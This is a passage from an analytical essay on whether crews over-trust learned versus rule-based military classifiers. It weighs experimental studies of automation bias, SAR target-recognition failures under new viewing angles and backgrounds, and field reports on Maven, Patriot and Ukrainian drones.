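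A crew may not need to know the exact error rate if it can tell when the rate has gone up. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The participants first spent at least 60 trials learning the aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over another 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped without warning by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a button marked "Failure" when they thought its overall reliability had fallen. Each person went through 12 such scenarios.

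Tan and colleagues then calculated how large a drop had to be for the chance of a report to reach 50%. After 100 trials, it was about 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. This threshold depends partly on how readily people press the button when nothing is wrong, so the higher figure for the 90% aid doesn't by itself show that people are worse at noticing faults in a more reliable machine. The fitted curves give the following chances that a typical participant has reported a failure by the end of the 100 trials.

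| Actual drop in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the 75% aid reported a failure in almost a third of the scenarios in which reliability hadn't changed. A five-point drop in reliability raised their chance of reporting a failure by 37 percentage points, compared with 46 for people with the 90% aid. By this measure, users of the more reliable aid were slightly better at telling a drop from no change. One reason may be that a five-point drop increases errors by half for an aid that was wrong 10% of the time, but by only a fifth for one that was wrong 25% of the time.

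The experiment does support a narrower claim, suggested by Tan and colleagues, that people who start with a reliable machine are more likely to assume its first few errors are chance. The low rate of false reports fits this. The assumption is reasonable if the machine has not changed, but it delays the response if the machine has begun to fail. In the first 40 trials, the difference between the two aids was too uncertain to interpret, and the estimated thresholds were near or above the largest drop tested.

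The conditions also made a fall in reliability easier to detect than it would be in most military work. The participants knew that reliability might fall, and detecting a fall was part of their job. They also had to check every output. A complacent operator checks few outputs, so most of the machine's new errors would go unnoticed and would not change the operator's opinion of it.

### The Paderborn experiment

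In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments, at Paderborn University and online, with a total of 131 people who had not been told to expect a decline. Some participants sorted coloured shapes into two types using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated images. In the first session, participants classified 216 images without help. In the second, at least a day later in the laboratory versions, they classified the same material with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

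The researchers generated the advice without AI, by having a computer pick right or wrong answers at random, at rates they had chosen. The advice was correct about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next three blocks, and returned to 90% for the last three. The participants didn't know about these changes.

Over the whole session, participants accepted 45% of the wrong advice and 86% of the correct advice. The first figure is f, defined earlier, but it includes images that participants would have got wrong without help. Peters and Scharlau recorded everyone's unaided answers, so we can use their counts to separate those images from the rest. One of the article's tables has two columns swapped, so the figures below follow its text and its more detailed breakdown.

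| Images | Wrong answers without advice | Wrong answers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | 34% | 14% |
| Advice was wrong | 33% | 45% |
| All | 34% | 21% |

Wrong advice therefore raised the share of wrong answers by about 12 percentage points. The true effect may be larger, because some participants practised again before the second session and might have been wrong less than 33% of the time by then. When participants had first answered correctly, they switched to the machine's wrong answer 35% of the time.

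The last row is less encouraging for human oversight than it looks. Advice cut participants' errors from 34% to 21%, but the advice was wrong in about 20% of cases, so accepting all of it would have produced very slightly fewer errors than the average participant made. Participants caught more than half of the machine's errors but cancelled that benefit by rejecting correct advice. Most had no special skill at the task, and they could win at most a small bonus. A trained image analyst might judge the advice better.

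The drop in the advice's accuracy hurt performance only while it lasted. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a statistic that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two categories apart. It was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 again afterwards. The researchers had expected people to become better at rejecting wrong advice after seeing so much of it, but they found no sign of this in the final blocks. The decline also didn't put people off the advice so much that they failed to benefit when it improved.

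The evidence on the participants' trust is less clear. According to the article's abstract, trust rose after the advice got worse, but according to its results and discussion, trust fell. In *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from TRR 318, the research programme to which the study belongs, Peters also says that trust fell and that it didn't fully recover when the advice improved. Trust therefore probably fell, though the coefficient for trust in the article's regression table, combined with the weights listed for it, would ordinarily indicate a rise. If trust did fall, the participants went on using the machine much as before despite trusting it less. Asking crews whether they trust a classifier would then be a poor substitute for recording what they do when it is wrong.

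Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning helps. All participants learned that the AI was very good but could make errors. In half of the conditions, they also read that some errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. Warned participants accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the rest. They also gained slightly less from correct advice. They performed a little worse overall, but the difference was too small to distinguish from no effect, and in one of the four experiments the warned group did better.

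This warning was a single written instruction at the start of a session, so its failure doesn't show that warnings are always useless. Peters and Scharlau mention another experiment, with a chatbot, in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. Their own warning may have failed because "be sceptical" contains no information about which advice is wrong, so a person who follows it can only reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

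### Deeper bias with less harm

Suppose an army replaces a machine that makes errors in 10% of cases with one that makes errors in 1%. The crew catches half of the old machine's errors but only a tenth of the new one's. Out of every 100 cases,

- the old machine leaves 10 × 0.5 = 5 uncaught errors
- the new machine leaves 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 uncaught errors

As in the earlier example, f rises, this time from 50% to 90%, but the number of uncaught errors falls unless the army gives the new machine more than five and a half times as many cases.

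The crew's lower effort may even be sensible. Let c be the cost of a check, L the cost of an accepted error and q the chance that a check catches an error that is there. A check is worth making if

e × q × L > c

If checks always catch errors, checking the machine with a 10% error rate is worthwhile when an error is more than ten times as bad as the effort and delay of a check. For the machine with a 1% error rate, an error has to be more than a hundred times as bad. Someone inspecting phone screens for scratches might reasonably stop checking somewhere between those two error rates. Someone approving air strikes should not, because a minute of an analyst's time matters very little compared with the lives of the people in a misidentified bus. The comparison is different for a crew facing what may be a ballistic missile, because a minute's delay could also kill people.

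This makes it hard to call people complacent. The word implies that they check too little, which the number of missed failures alone can't establish. The experiments on reliable automation show that monitoring gets worse, but whether people check too little depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort and delay checks involve. These differ greatly between a simulated fuel gauge and a missile battery.

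The stronger worry is about what happens if the new machine stops being so good. In the example, the crew with the old machine caught 5 errors in every 100 cases. With the new machine it catches 0.1, or one in every 1,000 cases, so nearly all the protection now comes from the machine's own accuracy. If the error rate goes back up to 10%, for instance because errors cluster in unfamiliar conditions, and the crew keeps its new habits, then

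10 × 0.9 = 9 uncaught errors per 100 cases

This is almost twice as many as with the old machine and the old habits. The crew would notice only slowly, because a crew that catches a tenth of all errors misses nine, on average, before it catches one, and it might then attribute that one to chance.

So the case against relying on a very accurate classifier depends on whether its accuracy lasts and how quickly crews respond if it doesn't. The evidence on response is mixed. The phone inspectors usually noticed a ten-point drop within 100 trials, but they were looking for one. The Paderborn participants reported no substantial change in trust when accuracy first fell from 90% to 75%, and reported one only after it fell further. No participant in either experiment had used a machine that was right 99% of the time for months.

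### The same mechanism in rule-based software

These calculations apply however the machine arrives at its labels. A rule-based classifier that makes one random error in 500 labels also gives an operator a 67% chance of seeing 200 correct labels in a row, and it leaves the operator just as unsure of its true error rate. The experiments don't depend on machine learning either. The automated routine that Parasuraman and colleagues used in 1993 simply missed a set share of malfunctions, and the advice in the Paderborn experiment came from a random number generator labeled as AI. People responded to how often the machine was right and to what else they had to do.

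Patriot's rule-based software could likewise seem flawless to any one crew, which might go through a whole deployment without a false missile label.

If a learned classifier is more accurate than the rule-based one it replaces, crews will probably check it less, and f will probably rise. Improving the rule-based system by the same amount, for example with better radar data or tighter criteria, would have much the same effect. If the learned classifier is less accurate than the old system, as it may be on a new battlefield, crews who see its errors have a reason to check it more. High reliability can therefore explain why people would defer to many learned classifiers, but it gives no reason to expect more deference to a learned classifier than to an equally accurate rule-based one.

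## How do learned classifiers fail differently from rule-based ones?

Two classifiers with the same error rate can fail in different situations. Real errors cluster in particular conditions, rather than falling at random as the calculations about clean records assumed. A crew may see thousands of correct labels in one place and a run of wrong ones in the next. Most measurements of this clustering come from automatic target recognition, software that detects and labels military objects in sensor data such as video or radar images.

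### A new angle

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports senior US Air Force intelligence officer Major General Daniel Simpson's description of a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. With the second sensor it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

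These figures are one general's spoken summary of a test on a program that was not in service. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show which change made performance worse.

In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) isolates the effect of the radar's viewing angle. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken with the radar looking down at four angles between 15 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on images from some of the angles and tested them on the others, always with the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time on new images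 from that angle, but did much worse at other angles.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57% | 37–73% |
| 30° | 39% | 30–47% |
| 45° | 26% | 22–30% |

Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The last row is close to Simpson's 25%. The tasks differ too much for the match to be strong evidence, but it suggests that the Air Force result was not an anomaly.

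Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. At a 15-degree gap, networks averaged 58% with one training angle and 56% with three. Shaya did not test whether a much larger collection would help. Armies may struggle to assemble one because pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are far harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, as Defense One points out.

### The ground around the vehicle

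A network learns whatever separates the labels in its training images, which may not be the vehicle. To test for this, Shaya blacked out the square containing the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested a network on what was left. He also did the reverse, blacking out everything except the square. He used ATRNet-STAR and an older collection, MSTAR, which shows ten military vehicles and has been the standard test for more than 25 years.

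| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle and nearest ground only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the first two rows, a network could usually identify a vehicle it had never been shown, presumably because images of the same vehicle tend to share the same patch of ground. This doesn't prove that a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also visible. The last row is better evidence that it does. Those networks were trained on two simple scenes, where they scored 96.8% on whole images, and then tested on cluttered scenes such as city streets and factory sites. In the cluttered scenes, networks given the whole image scored eight points lower than those given only the square, so the background was misleading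 them.

The background explains only part of the drop, though. The networks given only the square also fell, from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. The ground may still account for some of this, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square was ground or shadow.

Radar researchers first reported the problem with MSTAR in 2004. Li, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, explain that high scores masked it because MSTAR's training and test images have similar backgrounds, so a network that relies on the background passes the test. Dong, Han, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that networks trained on the target alone did significantly better than those trained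 on whole images. Shaya found this advantage only in new scenes, not under MSTAR's standard conditions.

Training on more radar images did not stop the network from relying on the background either. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it was four to six percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on familiar backgrounds. On whole images of new scenes, its accuracy was only 16.8%.

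A rule-based classifier that uses speed and descent is unaffected by the scenery, but it can also rely on cues that aren't properties of the object. Patriot's criteria included the lack of a transponder reply. Hostile objects usually don't reply, but silence isn't a property of a missile, just as yellow dust isn't a property of a truck. The difference is that engineers chose the transponder criterion and wrote it down.

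### Objects missing from the library

A classifier trained to label vehicles as tanks, trucks or buses will give a combine harvester one of those three labels unless engineers have added a way for it to answer "unknown". Jatho and Kroll (2022) similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?* that the software produces an answer even when a scene matches no pattern in its training data.

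Shaya tested a milder case that armies are likely to meet, in which the training data includes every vehicle type but lacks some types at the angle used in the test. All 40 types appeared in training at one angle, and thirty of them also appeared at the test angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised only 9% of test images of the other ten types and labelled almost 90% of them as one of the thirty. It recognised 22% when training included no images of any type at the test angle. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate that angle with the thirty types, because only they had appeared at it in training.

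This kind of failure is hard to notice from a system's overall record. With the angles 30 degrees apart, the network was right about 81.1% of images of the thirty types and 28.7% of images of the ten. If one image in 50 shows a missing type, overall accuracy is

0.98 × 81.1% + 0.02 × 28.7% ≈ 80.1%

which is only one point lower than if the missing types never appeared. If the missing type is a school bus, the one point matters a great deal.

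Rule-based classifiers can handle unfamiliar objects more naturally than learned ones, because an object that meets none of the written criteria can stay "unknown". But this works only if the criteria are narrow. In 2003, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them.

### Why the confidence score can stay high

Shaya counted wrong labels and did not measure confidence scores, although he describes the results as confident misidentifications. The Air Force test suggests that high confidence scores can accompany large errors, and a toy example shows how this happens.

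Suppose a classifier has two labels, "pickup" and "rocket launcher", and measures only the vehicle's length. Its training images show pickups about 5 metres long and launchers about 9 metres long. Training has produced a raw score for "launcher" that exceeds the raw score for "pickup" by 2 × (length − 7). With two labels, the softmax formula reduces to

p(launcher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (length − 7)))

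| Vehicle | Length | Score for "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two groups | 7 m | 0.50 |
| Typical launcher | 9 m | 0.98 |
| Articulated bus | 18 m | 0.9999999997 |

The bus resembles nothing in the training images, yet it gets the highest score of the three. The formula measures how far a vehicle lies on the launcher side of the 7-metre boundary, not how closely it resembles the launchers in the training set. The classifier therefore assigns low confidence only to vehicles that fall between its known groups.

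A real network uses many thousands of measurements, but most common designs behave similarly. Far enough from the training data, their raw scores usually grow in proportion to the distance, and the exponentials turn the growing difference between them into a score close to 1. Pixel values have limits, which restrict how far a photograph can be from the training data, so an unfamiliar image can get a high score, but many get middling ones.

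Training adds to the problem. The usual penalty for each training image is −ln(p), where p is the score for the correct label. The penalty is about 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and about 0.010 for a score of 0.99, so training keeps pushing scores up even after the classifier labels the images correctly. It doesn't penalize high scores on images outside the training collection, because it never uses those images. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards, but the corrections work better in familiar conditions than in new ones.

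### Decoys and deliberate deception

Armies used camouflage and dummy tanks long before either kind of classifier existed. Against a learned classifier, an enemy can also look for changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier assign a different label, as with the tape on the stop sign. Jatho and Kroll report that some researchers think this weakness may be unavoidable in current methods. They also doubt that adding sensors would solve it. More sensors would give an enemy more to imitate, but also more inputs to tamper with.

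ARI adds that an enemy might corrupt the training images so that the trained network consistently mistakes one kind of object for another. It also argues that a capable enemy can work out which inputs give the output it wants if the same input always produces the same output. This second argument applies at least as strongly to written rules, since a pilot who learns the speed at which a rule labels aircraft hostile can fly just below it. The enemy needs to know or guess the criterion to deceive a rule, whereas deceiving a network requires access to that network or a similar one, or enough chances to experiment.

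*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a more favourable account of learned software in Ukraine. It says the software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but that the models constantly need new battlefield data because the enemy keeps adapting.

### Reported accuracy in the field

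Figures for systems in use are scarcer than laboratory results and harder to interpret. Reports of the early accuracy of the Pentagon's Project Maven appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts the system's accuracy at about 80% one week after combat trials began. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) says that more than half of the system's early detections were wrong.

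Both could be true if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 people and vehicles. The software finds and correctly labels 80 of them, but it also marks 100 bushes and shadows as people. It found 80% of the real objects, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. An operator who sees only the detections would experience the 56% error rate.

Maven's accuracy also depended on where the military used it. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, the models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

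The Americans could fix some of this quickly. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that US personnel got contractors to retrain the algorithms on Ukrainian images overnight. By May 2022, three months into the invasion, Kraus says, an Army corps was frequently using Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day. That shows the software had become useful, though the count doesn't measure how many targets were correct. Manson says target recognition aboard American drones has not been successful so far, although the algorithms sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers. She partly blames late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones.

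Ukraine has far more experience with such drones. In *Smart weapons*, its defence ministry counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that its forces already use to strike targets. In the best-known estimate, CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) describes this as a three- or fourfold improvement.

This figure measures how often drones reach a target, not how often they recognise one correctly. Much of the gain comes from drones that keep flying when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The comparison also depends on the pilot. A Ukrainian official estimated in the Christian Science Monitor that most units flying by hand hit 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. A rate of 80% is 1.6 to 2.7 times as high as that of most units. The figure may also count a drone that flies accurately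 into the wrong vehicle as a success. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that both Russia and Ukraine had run into difficulties with machine-learning drones.

### How the failures compare

Anyone who reads Patriot's criteria can work out that a steeply descending jet with a dead transponder might meet them, but nobody can work out a network's errors by reading its weights. Still, ARI overstates the point when it says that designers can't reliably predict how performance degrades in new conditions. In Shaya's experiments, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees of difference between the training and test angles. The angle of a radar image is known before anyone looks at the label, so engineers can estimate the drop. That estimate gives only a rough error rate and doesn't identify which vehicles the network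 will get wrong. It also covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary, and an engineer might not think to test tanks without turrets.

Both types of software usually repeat an error if the input is identical. A written rule also repeats it for every object that meets the same conditions, which makes the pattern easier to find. Two images of one truck are never quite identical, so a network may mislabel the first and get the second right. A rule-based label can also change if the object is close to a threshold. The British investigators thought the Tornado's label would probably have changed as its flight path did.

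ARI also says that learned classifiers fail without the warning signs that operators of older software learned to recognise. The Air Force case supports the claim that learned classifiers fail without warning, but the Patriot crews of 2003 received no warning from their older software either. It showed them only the symbol for a missile. A network does produce a confidence score that might fall when its classification is likely to be wrong, though whether that score is useful is a separate question. Some warnings don't depend on the network's output. Shaya proposes that software compare the angle of each image with the angles in the training library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

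Copies of the same software share the same faults, whether the classifier is learned or rule-based. Suppose two drones each mislabel 2% of vehicles. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel the same vehicle in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, or one in 2,500. If they run identical software and see the vehicle from nearly the same position, both could be wrong in close to one case in 50. A commander who treats the second drone's label as independent confirmation would be making the same mistake that was possible when two Patriot batteries tracked the same nonexistent missile.

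Learned classifiers may share faults even when they are not copies of each other. Shaya trained each network three times with different random settings, and all three versions did about equally badly in new scenes, though this doesn't show that they mislabelled the same vehicles. If two suppliers train on the same images, their products may fail in the same places. Two teams writing rules separately could also make the same mistake, for example by both relying on transponders.

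### Are the errors rarer?

In familiar conditions they can be very rare, as the 99% on MSTAR shows. The average can hide a great deal, though. Suppose a classifier is wrong 20% of the time over snow and never anywhere else, and that snow makes up 1% of its work. Its overall error rate is

1% × 20% = 0.2%

or one in 500, the same as in the earlier example. A crew in the desert will never see an error, however many labels it checks. The rule of three can't help this crew judge how the classifier will do over snow, because the rule assumes that conditions stay the same. A crew that moves to the snow will meet about ten errors in its first shift of 50 labels.

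Clustering also changes the first-failure argument. With random errors at this rate, the invented acceptance rates of 80% for first errors and 30% for later ones gave an f of about 71%. In the snow, only one of the ten errors is the first, so

f = (1 × 80% + 9 × 30%) / 10 = 35%

A crew would catch a larger share of clustered errors than of scattered ones if it learned that the early labels were wrong, but in war it may not learn this. Even if it did, three or four errors would go uncaught in a single shift, while the desert crew would have none.

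Whether a network makes fewer errors than the rules it replaces depends on how often conditions change. Take the networks that were wrong about 3% of the time in their training scenes and 77% of the time in new ones, and compare them with an invented rule-based classifier that is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. If s is the share of work in new scenes, the two make equally many errors when

3% × (1 − s) + 77% × s = 20%

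which gives s ≈ 23%. With less unfamiliar work the network is more accurate, and with more the rules are. If the rules were wrong only 10% of the time, the balance would tip at about 9%.

How well rule-based systems perform also depends on where they are used. Kelsey Atherton explains in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that US Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 on the assumption that they would face heavy missile attacks, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft instead. That alone would have made more of their "missile" labels wrong, even if the software misread each aircraft no more often than before. In Shaya's new scenes, by contrast, the network became worse at recognising each vehicle. Rule-based systems can also become worse at identifying each aircraft, for example when transponders fail.

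The Army responded to the shootdowns partly with another written rule. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they typically still use automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. A human therefore decides whether to fire on a jet that the software classifies as an aircraft, but may not get to decide if the software misclassifies the jet as an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado.

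### Systems that combine both kinds

A weapon can contain both kinds of software, so its failures may not come from just one of them. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes long-range drones that navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images, then switch to recognising military equipment in live video for the final approach. An old satellite image could lead such a drone to the wrong place, where the scenery was not in the recognition software's training data.

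Written rules can also limit the harm from a learned classifier. Shaya's angle check is one example, and an army could add a rule that blocks any strike outside a set area or on any object that returns a friendly code. These rules would catch some of the network's errors but would have gaps of their own. The friendly-code rule, for instance, would not protect a friendly vehicle with a broken transponder. An operator who sees only the final label would not know whether a rule or a network had failed.

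## Do strange or unexplained errors make people rely on a machine more?

ARI expects crews to miss a learned classifier's errors because the errors are strange and the machine gives no reasons for its labels. But a strange or unexplained label could also make an operator suspicious. To catch an error, an operator has to check the label, find that it is wrong and then overrule the machine. If a, b and c are the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, then

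f = 1 − a × b × c

Suppose an operator checks half of the wrong labels (a = 0.5), finds the error in 80% of those checks (b = 0.8), and overrules the machine in 90% of the cases where he finds one (c = 0.9). He catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the errors, so f is 64%. A low value of a corresponds to the weak form of automation bias, and a low value of c to the strong form. A low value of b doesn't necessarily involve bias, because there may be nothing for the operator to find.

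### Errors that people rarely make

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has suggested that a machine may make mistakes a person might make, but must avoid ones people find absurd. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to both kinds of mistake. Participants judged whether a speed-dater wanted a second date, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether the person in a photograph was over 21. Of the 901 participants, 305 answered without help so the researchers could learn which questions people usually get right. The other 596 received advice.

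The researchers made the advice by taking the correct answers and reversing some of them. A "human-like" aid was wrong only on the questions that people most often got wrong, an "anti-human-like" aid was wrong only on those that people most often got right, and a third was wrong at random. All three were equally accurate. In one version of the experiment they were right 84% of the time, and in another they were as accurate as the majority vote of unaided people, which was right 60% to 76% of the time depending on the task. Each participant answered 50 questions, once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. After each of the first 25, they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

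When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 43% of the time with the human-like aid and 26% of the time with the anti-human-like one. But the anti-human-like aid contradicted them more often (in 57% of cases, compared with 26%), so it changed more answers overall (about 15%, compared with 11%).

These figures mix correct and wrong advice, and f concerns only the wrong advice. It also includes the aid's errors that participants had already made themselves. The article doesn't give f, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Let h be the share of questions that people get right unaided, m the share that the aid gets right, and A the share on which their answers match. Because each question has only two possible answers, the share that both get wrong is

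(A + 1 − m − h) / 2

Averaged over the tasks, h was about 63% and m about 75%. With the human-like aid, A was 74.4%, so both were wrong on about 17.9% of the questions. The aid was wrong on 24.7%, so participants had already made the same mistake in 17.9 / 24.7 = 72% of those cases. According to the article's regression, they accepted about 34% of the aid's other errors. This gives

f = 72% + 28% × 34% ≈ 82%

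The same calculation for each aid gives the following figures.

| Aid | Errors that participants had already made | Other errors that they accepted | Estimated f | Correct advice accepted when it contradicted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 72% | 34% | 82% | 47% |
| Random | 35% | 21% | 48% | 37% |
| Anti-human-like | 9% | 12% | 20% | 36% |

Participants were about four times as likely to accept an error that people often make as one that people rarely make, which is the opposite of what the argument about strangeness predicts. This estimate treats the groups as equally large and ignores the few people who abandoned an answer that the aid had confirmed, but the difference is far too large for these simplifications to explain.

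Most of the difference arose before participants saw any advice, because the anti-human-like aid was wrong on questions they could answer themselves. Participants' low opinion of this aid may also have contributed. They rated it as less accurate, less useful and less predictable than the human-like aid, even though the two were equally accurate. It is hard to tell how much this opinion lowered their acceptance of wrong advice, because people are also more confident in their own answers to easy questions.

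The anti-human-like aid helped most on the questions that people find hardest, but participants rejected 64% of its correct advice when it contradicted them. A machine that can identify camouflaged objects will often seem wrong when it is right, so an analyst might similarly reject the correct label "tank" for a tank hidden under what looks like a haystack. The anti-human-like aid still improved participants' accuracy slightly more than the human-like one did, although the difference was barely significant. Participants also used less of the help it could have given than they did with the human-like aid.

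The experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be in most military work. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they couldn't skip the check entirely. They also saw many errors, because the aids were wrong at least 16% of the time.

### Seeing a machine fail at something easy

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a machine fail at easy tasks reduces people's reliance on it more than seeing it fail at hard ones. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed at one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

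People bid less the more errors they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Those who had seen the tool fail at easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail at hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference, because two earlier studies had found that people judge a machine to be less accurate when it errs on easy tasks. Their participants' answers to a questionnaire about what they expected from AI were consistent with those findings. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

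Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly people can see where a tool works and where it fails. A calculator's strengths and weaknesses are nothing like a person's, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, both patterns were easy to recognise. The researchers expect people would rely less on a tool whose errors followed no visible pattern, but haven't yet tested this.

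A bid measures willingness to use a tool, not acceptance of its wrong answers. A soldier who doesn't want to use a classifier may still accept its label once it is on the screen. So this experiment doesn't conflict with the one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, because errors on easy tasks may do little extra damage to a tool's reputation and still be the easiest to catch.

Seeing errors can also make people rely less on good advice. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Some also did eight exercises in which they looked for faults in the AI's advice and explanations. The advice was wrong in half of the exercises. Those who did the exercises relied on the AI less but didn't become better at choosing when to rely on it. The researchers think seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have led people to underestimate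 it.

### Errors that nobody has seen yet

In all of these experiments, participants saw the machine fail before the researchers measured how they used it. An error can't make a crew suspicious before they have seen it, however absurd it would look. If a classifier makes no mistakes during the crew's training and then mislabels the first turretless tank in its view, the crew will still have all the trust they built up in training when that error occurs.

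Strangeness may matter more here, because learning about one odd error may not prepare a crew for the next. Suppose a crew meets 20 errors during a deployment and, as in the earlier illustration, accepts 80% of errors that are new to it and 30% of errors that it has learned to expect. If all 20 follow the same pattern, such as a fast jet with a dead transponder, only one is new:

f = (1 × 80% + 19 × 30%) / 20 ≈ 33%

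If the 20 errors are all of different kinds, each one is new and f is 80%. If they fall into 10 kinds with two errors each, f is 55%.

This calculation assumes that seeing one kind of error teaches people nothing about other kinds. But bids in the diagram experiment fell as errors accumulated, wherever the errors were, which suggests that people do generalize. A crew that has seen a classifier mistake a cow for a truck may become warier of all its labels. That wariness would help with the next unfamiliar error but would also make the crew reject more correct labels.

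How many kinds of error there are depends partly on what the crew has learned. Shaya's networks mislabelled many different vehicles when the radar pointed down at an unfamiliar angle. An operator who sees only the labels might take these for dozens of unrelated mistakes, but one who knows about the angle can treat them as a single kind, much as a Patriot crew could if it knew about dead transponders.

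### A video image and a radar symbol

People can recognise an error as absurd only if they can see the evidence against it. In the experiments on advice, participants saw the photograph, profile or review that the advice concerned. The drone operator is in a similar position when he has video of a water tanker and the software labels it a rocket launcher. If the picture is clear and he looks at it, he can easily reject such a strange label. He may find it harder to reject the same label on a lorry carrying pipes, because he might make that mistake himself.

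A missile crew looking at a symbol on a radar display has much less information. The display may also show the object's speed and height, but the software used those figures to choose the symbol. If the crew checks the symbol against them, it repeats the software's reasoning and will probably reach the same answer. When the Patriot system misclassified a Tornado descending towards its base, the error didn't look absurd on the display. For that crew, it was a human-like error, in the sense that people with the same data would have made it too.

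If a future learned classifier mistook an airliner for a missile because of a quirk in the radar echo, the crew would see the same symbol as for a real missile. Someone who could see the airliner would find the error bizarre, but nothing on the screen would look unusual. To catch it, the crew would need evidence that the classifier hadn't used, such as a flight plan, a report from another unit or a view through a camera.

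This makes the display and the available sensors at least as important as the type of software. Learned classifiers often work on images, so their users may have a picture to check, which is an advantage over a Patriot crew. They lose that advantage if the software sends headquarters only a map marker, if the picture is a radar image that the officer on duty can't read, or if there is no time to look.

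### Readable models and unusual cases

Opacity is the other half of ARI's argument. Researchers who advocate explainable AI often worry that people will reject an opaque machine, not that they will defer to it. Rogha (2023) writes in the review *Explain to Decide* that people hesitate to adopt technology they can't interpret and may not use a model they don't trust. If that is right, opacity could lower f and lead people to reject more correct advice.

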